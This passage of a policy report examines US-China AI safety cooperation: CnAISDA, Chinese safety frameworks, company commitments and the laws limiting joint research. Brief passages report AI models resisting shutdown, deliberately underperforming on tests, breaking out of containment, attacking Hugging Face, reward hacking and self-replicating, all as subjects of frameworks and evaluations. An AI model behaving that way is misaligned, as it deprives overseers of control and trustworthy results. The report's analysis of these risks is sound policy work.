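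Some members of the US Congress object to open research itself because they are concerned that China uses freely available findings to catch up in military technology (Tang and Klepper, 2025, *China and the US have long collaborated in 'open research'*). Stopping joint authorship would do little to prevent this, because Chinese laboratories could still read the papers. Keeping the findings secret would work better, but keeping safety research secret would also withhold it from other developers who need it, including American ones.

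## How much Chinese partners can say and change at home

A Chinese scientist who comes home from a dialogue convinced that AI is dangerous can do little alone, because ministries write the rules and companies decide what to build and release. Contact with foreigners restrains China only if the scientists can speak openly at home and someone with authority listens.

### Ties to the state

Nearly all the main partners have official ties. Tsinghua, BAAI, Shanghai AI Lab and the Chinese Academy of Sciences depend on state money, and several of their best-known people advise the government. Chinese university presidents are generally Communist Party officials (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*), and research at universities tends to follow national goals. These ties limit what professors can say, but they also make professors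 worth talking to, because professors are one of the main channels through which new policy ideas reach the party's leaders.

Xue Lan has the best access to policymakers. He heads I-AIIG at Tsinghua and is an outside adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet. He also chaired the science ministry's advisory body that published ethical norms for AI in 2021, which included a call to keep AI under human control. He may also have spread ideas abroad. In July 2024 several Chinese institutions published a paper, with Xue as lead drafter, that described AI safety as a global public good. The IDAIS scientists used the same phrase in Venice two months later, though this could be a coincidence, since economists have long used the term for shared problems.

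Zeng Yi sits on a national committee that helps shape AI policy. He also directs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which acts as a safety institute for the city and appears to test Chinese models. He campaigns abroad as well, and has warned the UN Security Council that advanced AI could cause human extinction.

Andrew Yao's influence comes mainly from science. He is China's only Turing Award winner, and his undergraduate class at Tsinghua has supplied talent to some of the country's leading AI start-ups. Xi Jinping sent him a public letter of praise. Yao speaks more bluntly than most. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024, he compared AI to a new species far more powerful than people and said that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated".

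A prominent scientist can evidently say this at a large public event in China. State bodies also publish unflattering test results. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank found that most of the coding models it tested lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks.

It is harder to know what the scientists leave out. Yao didn't blame any ministry or Chinese company in his warning. Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister, has publicly disagreed with Yoshua Bengio, who thinks open-source models could lead to catastrophe as they become more powerful. She accepted that they may be easier to misuse but argued that openness makes their faults easier to find. Plenty of Western researchers agree with her. But her position also best suits Chinese developers, many of whom release open models, and foreigners can't easily tell whether she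 could have argued the opposite. Beijing's limits on foreign travel give researchers another reason to be careful.

### How CnAISDA came about

The clearest case of Chinese partners changing something at home is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). Singer and colleagues pieced together its history from dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese news reports and party documents. Guest, one of those colleagues, supports safety dialogues and so had some reason to hope that contact works.

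Their account begins with a few Chinese scientists who worried about catastrophic risks in the late 2010s. In November 2023, at the Bletchley summit, Britain and the United States announced the first government AI safety institutes, and some of the Chinese scientists wanted one too. At BAAI's conference in June 2024, comments by the American physicist Max Tegmark prompted several Chinese panellists to support the idea. The next month the party's leadership set a goal of "establishing an AI safety supervision and regulation system". The official explanation of that goal mentioned jobs, privacy and international norms, so the goal wasn't obviously about losing control of AI.

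Several groups competed to become the Chinese institute. New organisations appeared in Beijing and Shanghai, along with websites that claimed to represent the institute. Zeng announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June, and in September he showed a slide naming a slightly different body during a speech at the UN. The government did not confirm anything for months.

CnAISDA launched in February 2025 at a side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris. The hosts were I-AIIG, led by Xue, and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, led by Yao. Fu Ying presented it as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. Xue, Yao, Fu and Zeng were the four important figures in building it. The government combined existing institutions instead of creating a new agency, and so avoided favoring one of them.

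Most of the members were already familiar to foreign safety researchers, including Tsinghua, BAAI, Shanghai AI Lab and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry. The exception is the China Center for Information Industry Development, another body under that ministry. It coordinates more than 20 organisations, including the semiconductor industry's association, and does some work for the military industry. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may be there to handle administration or to represent industrial development. Its membership is relevant to anyone worried about who can obtain what a Chinese partner learns.

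Foreign examples clearly influenced CnAISDA, but it is less clear how much private contact mattered, because Chinese officials could read about the British and American institutes in the news. Dialogues and joint statements probably helped by giving Yao, Xue and Zeng a reputation abroad, which made them the obvious people to represent China. The government also had a reason to support them even if it did not fear catastrophe. According to DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), the international network of safety institutes had left China out when it began, and CnAISDA was a way to claim a place in it. Singer and colleagues also think that the government backed CnAISDA mainly to take part in global discussions.

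### What CnAISDA lacks and what it has done

The British institute, which tests frontier models, started with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. In June 2025, CnAISDA seemed to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own. Its phone number and address were at Tsinghua, and its website was only in English. Its English name puts "safety" before "development", while its Chinese name reverses the order. Fu said it had government support, but nobody has explained which part of the government gave it.

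Singer and colleagues proposed judging CnAISDA's influence by whether China's leaders took frontier safety seriously at the World AI Conference in July 2025, and whether concrete commitments followed. The result was mixed. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the event, Premier Li Qiang told the conference that humanity should always control AI. Companies also signed a second round of safety commitments, this time under CnAISDA's name, but DeepSeek, then China's most famous AI developer, was not among the signatories.

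Since then CnAISDA has mostly brought people together. At the 2026 conference it organised a closed evening discussion of frontier AI and critical infrastructure, according to Tsinghua AIIG's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026). The co-hosts included Tsinghua's CISS and the Academy of Contemporary China and World Studies, which belongs to the state's foreign-language publishing group. The Academy works on China's image abroad, which makes it a reasonable partner for public diplomacy but a strange one for a technical discussion of evaluation and standards.

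Some of its members do test models. CAICT invited Chinese companies to register for safety tests in June and July 2026, after which it would issue certificates and publicise the results, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Buyers can learn something useful from such tests, but a company that expects to do badly can choose not to take part.

### Safety ideas in official documents

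The AI Safety Governance Framework is the best place to look for influence on Chinese policy. TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, has published a version every September since 2024 with guidance from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The first version already covered frontier risks in some depth, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17*. The second gave more space to misuse and loss of control.

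The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that the second version's acknowledgements list the most influential technical bodies close to the government, along with leading laboratories, universities and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei. People who had met foreign safety researchers could easily have contributed, but the list doesn't show who proposed the passages on loss of control or where they got the idea.

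Version 3.0, from September 2026, goes further. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) includes preventing loss of control in one of its five principles. Its preface warns that AI has begun to accelerate its own improvement and that people may fail to predict or control where it goes. The framework also calls for work on shared rules for catastrophic risks and has a separate appendix on managing the risks of AI agents. According to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the drafters included a state institute for internet research and one of the regulator's own data centres, along with research institutes and companies.

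The passage on models that resist shutdown, deliberately do badly in tests and break out of containment very probably draws on foreign research, though it cites only "industry reports". American researchers had reported the first two kinds of behaviour, and the third closely resembles the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face that July. The incidents were public, so the drafters did not need a dialogue to learn of them.

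Another passage has a domestic source. In April 2025 the Politburo, the party's top policymaking body, held a study session on AI. The official summary called for systems of technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response, and version 3.0 repeats those words almost exactly. Singer and colleagues suggest that the people behind CnAISDA may be influencing the leadership's thinking. If so, they probably affected the framework indirectly, by helping to change what the leaders said. Nobody has published evidence that a particular briefing did this.

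The framework also contains points that Western safety researchers are unlikely to have suggested. It calls promoting innovation the first priority, and its list of safety risks includes certain countries using export controls to cut off supplies of chips and software. It looks as though many institutions drafted the document together, with specialists in frontier risk contributing some passages and other officials contributing others.

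The framework is guidance, not law. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, which covers the second version, says that the regulator had become cautious about new binding rules and used the annual updates to keep its influence. It also argues that much of the academic debate has had little effect on policy. The state-affiliated think tank that criticised coding models accepted that people could lose control of very advanced AI, but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term.

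The security ministry has different priorities. In September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay that set out six kinds of AI risk. According to Lee, Chen started with political security, including fake videos of leaders that might cause unrest. He wanted stronger party leadership and better control of online information, and did not propose slowing AI down. Lee asks whose control Xi means when he calls for "human control" of AI. A dialogue participant may mean that people must be able to shut a system down, while a security official may mean that the party must decide what the system says.

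### The Shanghai framework

The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, by Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, is much closer to Western work. It deals with severe risks and tells a developer what to do when a model becomes dangerous. A "yellow line" gives early warning, and a "red line" marks a level of risk that nobody should accept. Between them the lines create three zones:

- In the green zone, the developer can release the model normally but must keep monitoring it.
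- In the yellow zone, it needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release.
- In the red zone, it must suspend development, release or both.

In 2025 the laboratory used the framework to test recent models in seven areas, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, deception and self-replication. All the models fell into the green or yellow zone. In a second round, in February 2026, the laboratory added a harder self-replication test, in which the model had limited resources, and tried out ways to reduce the risks.

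The laboratory's use of WMDP, an American question set that Meta also uses, is a documented foreign link. Concordia staff also help to write international safety reports. The idea of red lines may have come from IDAIS, but the term is common. The tests are real technical work by a Chinese state laboratory on the risks that foreign safety researchers care about most. They would matter more if developers used them to decide whether to release a model, because tests of a model already on the market cannot prevent its release.

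### What Chinese companies promised

At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks stating what level of risk would make them act. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, was the only Chinese company among them. Two other Chinese companies, 01.AI and MiniMax, joined later.

In December 2024 China's AI industry alliance, which works under the industry ministry's guidance, released a set of domestic commitments. Seventeen companies signed, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) covers the commitments alongside CnAISDA's launch. Singer and colleagues treat them as a Chinese version of the Seoul promises, which their timing and form make very plausible. Concordia's founder, Brian Tse, sits on one of the alliance's safety committees and could easily have carried the idea there, but none of this proves that he or anyone else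 brought it from Seoul.

DeepSeek has given no public reason for its absence from the second round. It may have disliked the new text or had no interest in an international event. Lee cites a report that the company tests its models for frontier risks but doesn't publish the results. Outsiders can therefore infer more from its absence about how open it is than about how careful it is.

By autumn 2025, none of the three Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had met them, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*. Compliance was incomplete elsewhere too. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted 20 signatories in 2025, of which 12 had published a policy. Five of the eight that had not were from outside China.

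The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (December 2025), which grades leading developers, ranked no Chinese company in its top three. Its reviewers praised several practices that Chinese law requires, including labeling AI-generated content and reporting incidents. They also noted that Z.ai had disclosed more about how it assesses risk.

By the summer of 2026 all the leading American developers had published frameworks, which put them ahead of most Chinese companies. But the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) said that these frameworks had "weak teeth". Some lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who makes the final decision. The two countries therefore differ more in what their companies publish than in what anyone can force those companies to do.

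Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) found in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* that Chinese laboratories still treat safety largely as a matter of complying with rules, and that regulators care more about content than about catastrophic risk. The companies have a good commercial reason for their approach, because a politically sensitive answer can get a developer into trouble immediately, while nobody in China has yet punished a developer for failing to test whether a model might escape control.

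Some companies have nevertheless begun to do more. Headlines in Concordia AI's 2026 briefings mention a staged release of Z.ai's GLM-5.3, limits on the use of Moonshot's Kimi model for cyberattacks, and DeepSeek's efforts to stop its agents from "reward hacking", or finding a way to score well without doing the task. In November, Z.ai staff helped write the framework for open models with Concordia. If Z.ai adopts it, the company will have come close to doing what it promised in Seoul two and a half years earlier.

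Chinese regulators and companies can also act quickly without being prompted by a foreign meeting. When the AI agent OpenClaw became popular in China, users of the messaging app WeChat shared one warning about it more than 100,000 times. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that the national cyber-emergency centre then gave separate advice to users, companies and cloud providers. TC260 drafted a guide to using the agent, from installation to removal. The industry alliance had already persuaded 13 companies to sign commitments on agent safety. A problem that ordinary users could see seems to have led to detailed guidance sooner than years of discussion about future risks did.

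### Measuring the risk from models

Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform provides more direct evidence of how models behave than promises do. It runs the same tests on models from 15 leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. According to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, the tests cover cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. Concordia scores each model's capabilities and safeguards in each area, then combines the two scores into a risk index. Common tests make it possible to compare companies and follow changes over time, which is difficult when each developer tests its own models.

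In May 2026 Concordia reported that safeguards against misuse were improving, while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Concordia had launched a new version of the platform a few weeks earlier, so part of the rise may come from changes to the tests, if it made any. The indices can also rise when models become more capable, even if their safeguards are as good as before. And because the platform covers Western and Chinese developers together, the overall rise doesn't show how much risk from Chinese companies' models has changed.

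The results help show how much a Chinese partner can say. Concordia launched the new version at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, the same month Xi spoke there, and soon published a worrying result about an industry the government wants to promote. An outside group could repeat a sample of the tests to check whether Concordia is lenient with the companies it advises.

### Influence from within or a face for foreigners

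On a hopeful reading, a small group of well-connected experts has used the government's wish for influence abroad to get its own concerns into Chinese policy. Singer and colleagues lean towards this view, and MIRI is more optimistic still. On a sceptical reading, the same experts make China look reassuring at international meetings while the ministries carry on as before.

CnAISDA fits the sceptical view better, or at least it did in 2025, when it had an English website but no budget. The standards committee's framework fits that view less well. It has an English translation, but it also gives detailed instructions in Chinese on how to build and run AI agents, which a government would hardly need if it only wanted to impress foreigners. The company commitments are weak evidence for either view, because Western companies have also promised more than they have delivered.

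Both views could be right about different people. Officials may have backed CnAISDA to improve China's image, and its members may still have used it to make their case at home. The disagreement will matter most when safety conflicts with something the government wants. The government's "AI+" plan aims for more than 70 per cent adoption of AI agents and similar products by 2027, and more than 90 per cent by 2030. A regulator that held back a popular agent for resisting shutdown would slow that plan.

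Chinese developers must already register their models and test them, mainly for forbidden content, so it would be a fairly small change to the law to add tests for weapons knowledge or loss of control and refuse to register models that fail. Such a change would be much better evidence of Chinese experts' influence than another statement or framework.

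## Laws and politics that restrict the links

American and Chinese scientists are generally allowed to discuss AI safety, but both governments restrict the technology, people and money that joint work can require. The rules depend mostly on what is transferred, who receives it and whether it is already public, so research is not exempt just because it aims to make AI safer.

### American export rules

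The US Commerce Department's export rules cover information as well as goods. If an American laboratory shows controlled technology or source code to a Chinese colleague in California, the rules treat this as a "deemed export" to China. The rules do not cover published information or fundamental research, which is research that scientists intend to publish and are free to publish. Two professors can therefore discuss a published safety test anywhere, but a Chinese doctoral student may need a licence to work with controlled code that a company gave the university in confidence.

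Stricter rules apply to organisations on the US Commerce Department's Entity List. Americans need a licence to send them most American goods, software and unpublished technology. The department added Z.ai to the list in January 2025. In March 2025 it added BAAI, which had hosted the 2024 IDAIS meeting on red lines. American scientists can still speak at BAAI's conference or write a paper with its staff, but sending it unpublished code without a licence could break the rules.

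In June 2026 the department stretched these rules a long way when it ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreigner access to its Mythos and Fable models. The order also applied to foreigners living in the United States, including the company's own employees, as Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone, including outside safety researchers.

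The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the order was unusual because it treated the model itself as controlled technology and using it over the internet as an export. But in three official opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department had said that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was also considering a Remote Access Security Act to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have it.

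The department withdrew the order on 30 June, after Anthropic added safeguards. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the withdrawal letter, which also lifted the licence requirement for deemed exports. The withdrawal did not settle whether the order was lawful. A customer with employees in Canada had already sued, and the department could send a similar letter to another company. A university that wants to let a Chinese partner query an unreleased model therefore can't be sure whether the law allows this.

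### Sanctions and AI conferences

The US Treasury's list of Specially Designated Nationals (SDNs) is much harsher than the Entity List, because Americans may not provide services to anyone on it. The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the most important AI conferences, counts peer review, editing and publishing as services. According to its *Institutional Eligibility* page, NeurIPS refuses submissions from SDNs and from anyone it reasonably believes represents or is affiliated with one, but accepts them from institutions on the milder American lists.

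For a few days in March 2026, NeurIPS seemed to have a much wider ban. Its new handbook linked to a government search tool that covers many more restrictions, and Chinese researchers concluded that the conference would reject papers from any institution under American sanctions. Senior Chinese researchers resigned from conference roles, and the China Computer Federation urged its members to disengage unless the rule changed (Caixin Global, 2026). The China Association for Science and Technology accused NeurIPS of bringing "political hegemony into academic exchanges" (Tang, 2026, *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization*). The association also stopped taking applications to fund travel to the conference.

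NeurIPS reversed the change on 27 March and apologised. Baptista of Reuters reported that it blamed a miscommunication with its lawyers. NeurIPS said its corrected policy matched those of ACM and IEEE, the two largest professional bodies in computing and electronics, so other major conferences probably have the same restrictions. Staff of an institution like BAAI, which is on a trade list, can still submit a paper.

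The mistake was easy to make. Even the corrected page wrongly places the office that runs the SDN list in the State Department instead of the Treasury. Volunteers who run a conference or a dialogue are rarely experts in sanctions law. To be safe, they may exclude more people than the law requires.

### Visas, grants and bills in Congress

Chinese scientists need a visa to attend meetings in the United States. A presidential proclamation of May 2020 bars Chinese graduate students and researchers from entering the country if they have ties to institutions that support China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which directs civilian research towards military uses. The proclamation does not name those institutions, so applicants may not know in advance whether it applies to them. It has remained in force through two changes of president.

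In May 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio promised to "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students in critical fields. That August, Trump said 600,000 Chinese students were welcome. A student planning a five-year doctorate in AI safety can't rely much on either statement. Pressure for tighter rules continued in June 2026, when two senior Republican senators urged the administration to curb Chinese nationals' access to the US national laboratories, according to IANS's *Chinese access to US labs draws Senate scrutiny* (2026).

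Researchers who apply for US federal grants must disclose their foreign posts and funding. Under a 2022 law, agencies may not fund anyone who belongs to a "malign foreign talent recruitment program", a category that includes Chinese schemes that reward scientists for transferring know-how. Giving a talk or writing an ordinary joint paper generally doesn't count as membership, but a paid visiting post at a Chinese university might. Between 2018 and 2022, the Justice Department prosecuted several academics over undisclosed Chinese ties, though some of the cases failed. It dropped its charges against the MIT engineer Gang Chen in January 2022.

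The science agreement between the US and Chinese governments does little to support joint work on AI safety. They signed it in 1979 and renewed it in December 2024 for the five years to August 2029. The new version covers only basic research between government bodies and excludes critical and emerging technologies, including AI. This doesn't stop a professor at Berkeley from writing a paper with one at Tsinghua, but a US government laboratory can't use the agreement as the basis for working with a Chinese one on AI safety.

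In January 2025, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, proposed the Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act, which would prohibit Americans from doing AI research and development in China or with Chinese institutions, including universities. If it had been in force, American researchers probably could not have written the joint paper on red lines with colleagues from Shanghai AI Lab and Fudan. The bill has not become law and will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

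The House of Representatives went further with the SAFE Research Act, which would have denied federal science funding to researchers who work with certain Chinese institutions. The House put it into the annual defence bill in 2025, but negotiators left it out of the final version. Opinion in Congress is divided, and in September 2026 a group of House Democrats called for more contact between the US and Chinese governments (House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats, *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China*, 2026).

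### Chinese rules

In early 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese authorities were advising leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers not to travel to the United States. Officials reportedly feared that travellers would reveal secrets, or that the US government would detain one of them to use in negotiations. Those who went anyway had to report their plans beforehand and describe afterwards whom they had met. The authorities have not published the advice, so outsiders can't tell exactly whom it covers or whether it still applies. Western participants in a dialogue should probably assume that some of their Chinese colleagues will have to report on the discussions.

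China's secrecy law, revised in 2024, also requires state bodies to protect "work secrets", which are not state secrets but could cause harm if leaked. The term is vague enough that a careful scientist at a state laboratory will ask permission before discussing an unreleased model. The rules on sending data abroad are less restrictive. Since March 2024, they have not required official review of data from academic cooperation unless it includes personal information or "important data", meaning data that could harm national security or the public interest.

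On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some related to models, agents and computing clusters. The main exceptions, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), are technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers, and foreigners' use of Chinese models through a website, an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. The public could comment until 15 November, but exporters have had to register certain transfers since the day of the announcement.

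The draft is milder than what officials had considered. In July they told Chinese AI companies that leaking proprietary model technology might become an offence under the National Security Law, according to RANE (2026), a risk intelligence company. Such a rule could have made it dangerous for Chinese researchers to describe unpublished results, even at a closed dialogue. Concordia AI headlined its October briefing on the controls "not the end of open weight".

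Registration doesn't seem to take long. A social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster said on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered to release models openly and license them overseas, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). But these are well-known companies whose success abroad suits the government, and a university group with no export lawyers may find registration harder.

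The ministry said one of its aims was to prevent the misuse of systems that can write and modify malicious software on their own. Researchers who test models for hacking ability therefore have more reason to worry about the final rules than those who study, for example, how models behave in groups.

Beijing can also ban cooperation with a particular foreign organisation. On 5 August 2026 it put seven American entities, one of them a nongovernmental organisation, on its Countermeasures List. People and organisations in China may not do business or cooperate with them (CMS, *China strengthens counter-sanctions and export control regime*, 2026). If Beijing listed a nonprofit that organises safety dialogues, Chinese participants would have to stay away from those dialogues. This is a more direct threat than China's law on foreign nonprofits, which only governs what such groups do on the mainland.

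### A joint test of each other's models

Suppose a group at an American university and a state-backed laboratory in Shanghai want to run the same safety test on each other's models. Each has released one model openly and is still working on another. Neither party is on a sanctions list or the Entity List. The table shows roughly how the rules apply to each step as of December 2026, assuming China's final controls follow the draft.

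| Step | American rules | Chinese rules |
|---|---|---|
| Agree on a published test method | Allowed | Allowed |
| Download and test each other's open models | Allowed | Allowed |
| Let the partner query an unreleased model online | Probably allowed, but unclear since June 2026 | Outside the draft controls, but secrecy rules still apply |
| Send the partner a copy of an unreleased model | Allowed if it comes from fundamental research and the group intends to publish it; otherwise it may need a licence | Likely to need registration now, and a licence if the final controls cover the technology |
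| Share unpublished questions about weapons or hacking | Need a licence if they contain controlled technology | Unclear; may need a licence or count as secret |
| Exchange overall scores | Allowed | Usually allowed |
| Visit the partner's laboratory | The Chinese visitor needs a visa and may not get one | The Chinese visitor probably needs an employer's permission |
| Publish the results together | Allowed | Allowed if the paper contains no secrets |

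The easiest form of joint testing requires the two groups to exchange almost nothing. Each group runs a published test on the other's open model in its own country, and they compare scores by video call. This could still show whether two teams get the same result from the same test, which should be known before anyone uses such tests to check an agreement. It would reveal nothing about unreleased models, which are the ones that might surprise people.

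Query access would solve much of that problem, since neither side would have to hand over its model. The Chinese draft clearly exempts it. The American department's older opinions still support it, but the June order conflicts with them, and a university's lawyers may well refuse to let the group rely on opinions that the department has ignored. It could then be easier for American researchers to test an unreleased Chinese model than for Chinese researchers to test an unreleased American one. A Chinese laboratory that cares about reciprocity might not accept those terms.

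If the partner were BAAI instead of the Shanghai laboratory, the American group would probably need a licence for most unpublished technology it sent. If a federal grant paid for the work, the group would have to disclose the partner, and the agency might object. A Chinese student on the American team could need a licence to see controlled test questions, even if nobody sent them abroad.

### The Capitol panel

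The political damage that contact with Chinese researchers can do became obvious on 29 April 2026, when Senator Bernie Sanders held a panel at the US Capitol on the "existential threat" of AI. Two of the four speakers, Zeng Yi and Xue Lan, joined by video from China. The others were Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, and David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal.

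The discussion lasted about 75 minutes and was open to anyone online. All four speakers agreed that Geoffrey Hinton's warning of a 10 to 20 per cent chance of AI wiping out humanity was not overstated, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists* (2026). Zeng said current systems already pose catastrophic risks, partly because people overestimate how much the systems understand. Xue called the US–China AI race an "inaccurate narrative". He acknowledged the rivalry but wanted "safe zones" for cooperation on safety, according to Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* (2026).

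Criticism began before the event. Fox News stressed both men's links to the Chinese government. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen objected to Sanders including scientists from China, according to Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026). Sanders answered that if Trump could sit down with Xi, "leading scientists in America can sit down with leading scientists in China". Less than five months later, Bessent proposed the AI incident channel to Beijing, so he evidently had no objection to discussing AI risks with China when his own government held the talks.

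Sanders did not back down, and on 11 May, before Trump's trip to Beijing, he called on the two leaders to let top scientists share technical information and develop red lines, according to his Senate office's *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks*. He did not say which technical information he meant, so his proposal goes further than many advocates of selective cooperation would like.

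### The charge of foreign influence

A week later the Bitcoin Policy Institute, an American think tank that campaigns for US leadership in computing, published Bitcoin Policy Institute's *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI* (2026). It called the panel "the culmination of an influence campaign" and connected it to a bill that Sanders had introduced a month earlier to halt the building of new AI data centres. The institute described three kinds of foreign influence:

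- Chinese and Russian state media, which run stories about the harm American data centres do;
- Neville Roy Singham, an American businessman in Shanghai, whose money supports left-wing nonprofits that oppose US chip controls;
- European billionaires, chiefly Hansjörg Wyss and Alan Parker, whose foundations give to American campaign groups, some of which signed a letter demanding a halt to new data centres.

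The institute is right that Zeng and Xue have official roles, and audiences ought to know about them. It also shows that both have appeared often in Chinese state media. In 2022 Zeng wrote an article for *China Daily* that used one of Xi Jinping's foreign-policy slogans, and in 2025 Xue told the state broadcaster that American chip restrictions had pushed Chinese companies to innovate. A listener could reasonably wonder which of their remarks were personal views. Listeners could wonder the same about many Chinese participants in safety dialogues, so it would help if organisers disclosed such ties themselves.

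The evidence for an influence campaign behind the panel is much weaker. The institute traces money to groups that oppose data centres or chip controls, but it documents no Chinese funding of AI safety groups and no payment connected with the panel. None of the donors it names is a known funder of IDAIS. The institute also does not show that anyone in Beijing asked Sanders to invite the two scientists.

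It also makes an important mistake in saying that Xue repeated his argument against export controls at the Capitol two months after making it on Chinese television. The television interview took place in February 2025, 14 months before the Capitol panel, and neither Axios nor Broadband Breakfast mentions him discussing chip controls in its account of the panel.

The accusation has nevertheless persisted. IANS's *China targets US AI buildout* (2026) reports that in September 2026 witnesses told a congressional panel that China was using bot networks, state media and groups in the United States to turn the public against AI infrastructure. That could well be true, but opposing a data centre in Virginia is different from asking Chinese scientists how to test a model. Treating the two as one movement makes any American who works with Zeng or Xue look suspect.

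### Attacks on the funders

In the same month, the Trump administration turned against effective altruism, a movement that urges people to use evidence to work out how to do the most good. Its supporters helped build and fund the field of AI safety. Scribner (2026) reported in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* that the Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" and that Trump's adviser David Sacks spoke of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Scribner names Coefficient Giving among the organisations with ties to the movement.

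Coefficient Giving, under its old name, was the largest known donor to the Safe AI Forum. But the officials attacked calls to slow AI development, and there is no sign that they singled out dialogues with Chinese scientists. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, describes the attacks as a way to discredit public worry about AI before it leads to legislation. Later that month the administration agreed to its own AI dialogue with China.

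The same donor could still face both accusations, so one whom officials already call un-American has an obvious reason to avoid grants that involve Beijing. Congressional committees have demanded documents from nonprofits in Singham's network and asked the tax authorities to examine the groups. A similar inquiry into a group that runs dialogues would take up its time and incur legal fees even if it had done nothing wrong. No funder has publicly withdrawn from the links for this reason. The Future of Life Institute paused fellowships, but the pause was not limited to those on China.

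### Cancelled trips and lost work

Few losses have been documented. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the founder of a large Chinese AI start-up cancelled a trip to the United States in 2024 on instructions from Beijing. Because of the quarrel over NeurIPS, the conference lost some senior Chinese volunteers, although it is unclear how many came back after the apology. Neither case was about safety research in particular.

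There seems to be no public case of the United States refusing entry to someone invited to an AI safety dialogue, but organisers have mostly avoided that risk by meeting elsewhere. NeurIPS chose Sydney for 2026, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* (2026), so Chinese researchers did not need an American visa to attend.

Contact has continued in places where both sides can go. The speakers at Concordia AI's safety forum in Shanghai in July 2026 included Yoshua Bengio, the American scholar Alondra Nelson, Xue Lan and Zhou Bowen. Such a meeting may be harder to hold in Washington. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) reports that the three speakers announced for another Sanders briefing that September were Hinton, Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face attack. None works in China.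 The April criticism may have influenced that choice, but Chinese speakers were also less needed at a briefing that followed an attack by American AI agents.

Most of the work that the restrictions prevent would not appear in public records, because professors don't announce the joint projects they decide aren't worth the paperwork, and students who expect a visa refusal may never apply. The falling share of papers with both Chinese and American authors is consistent with such decisions but doesn't prove them. A survey asking safety researchers in both countries which projects they had given up, and why, would be far more informative.
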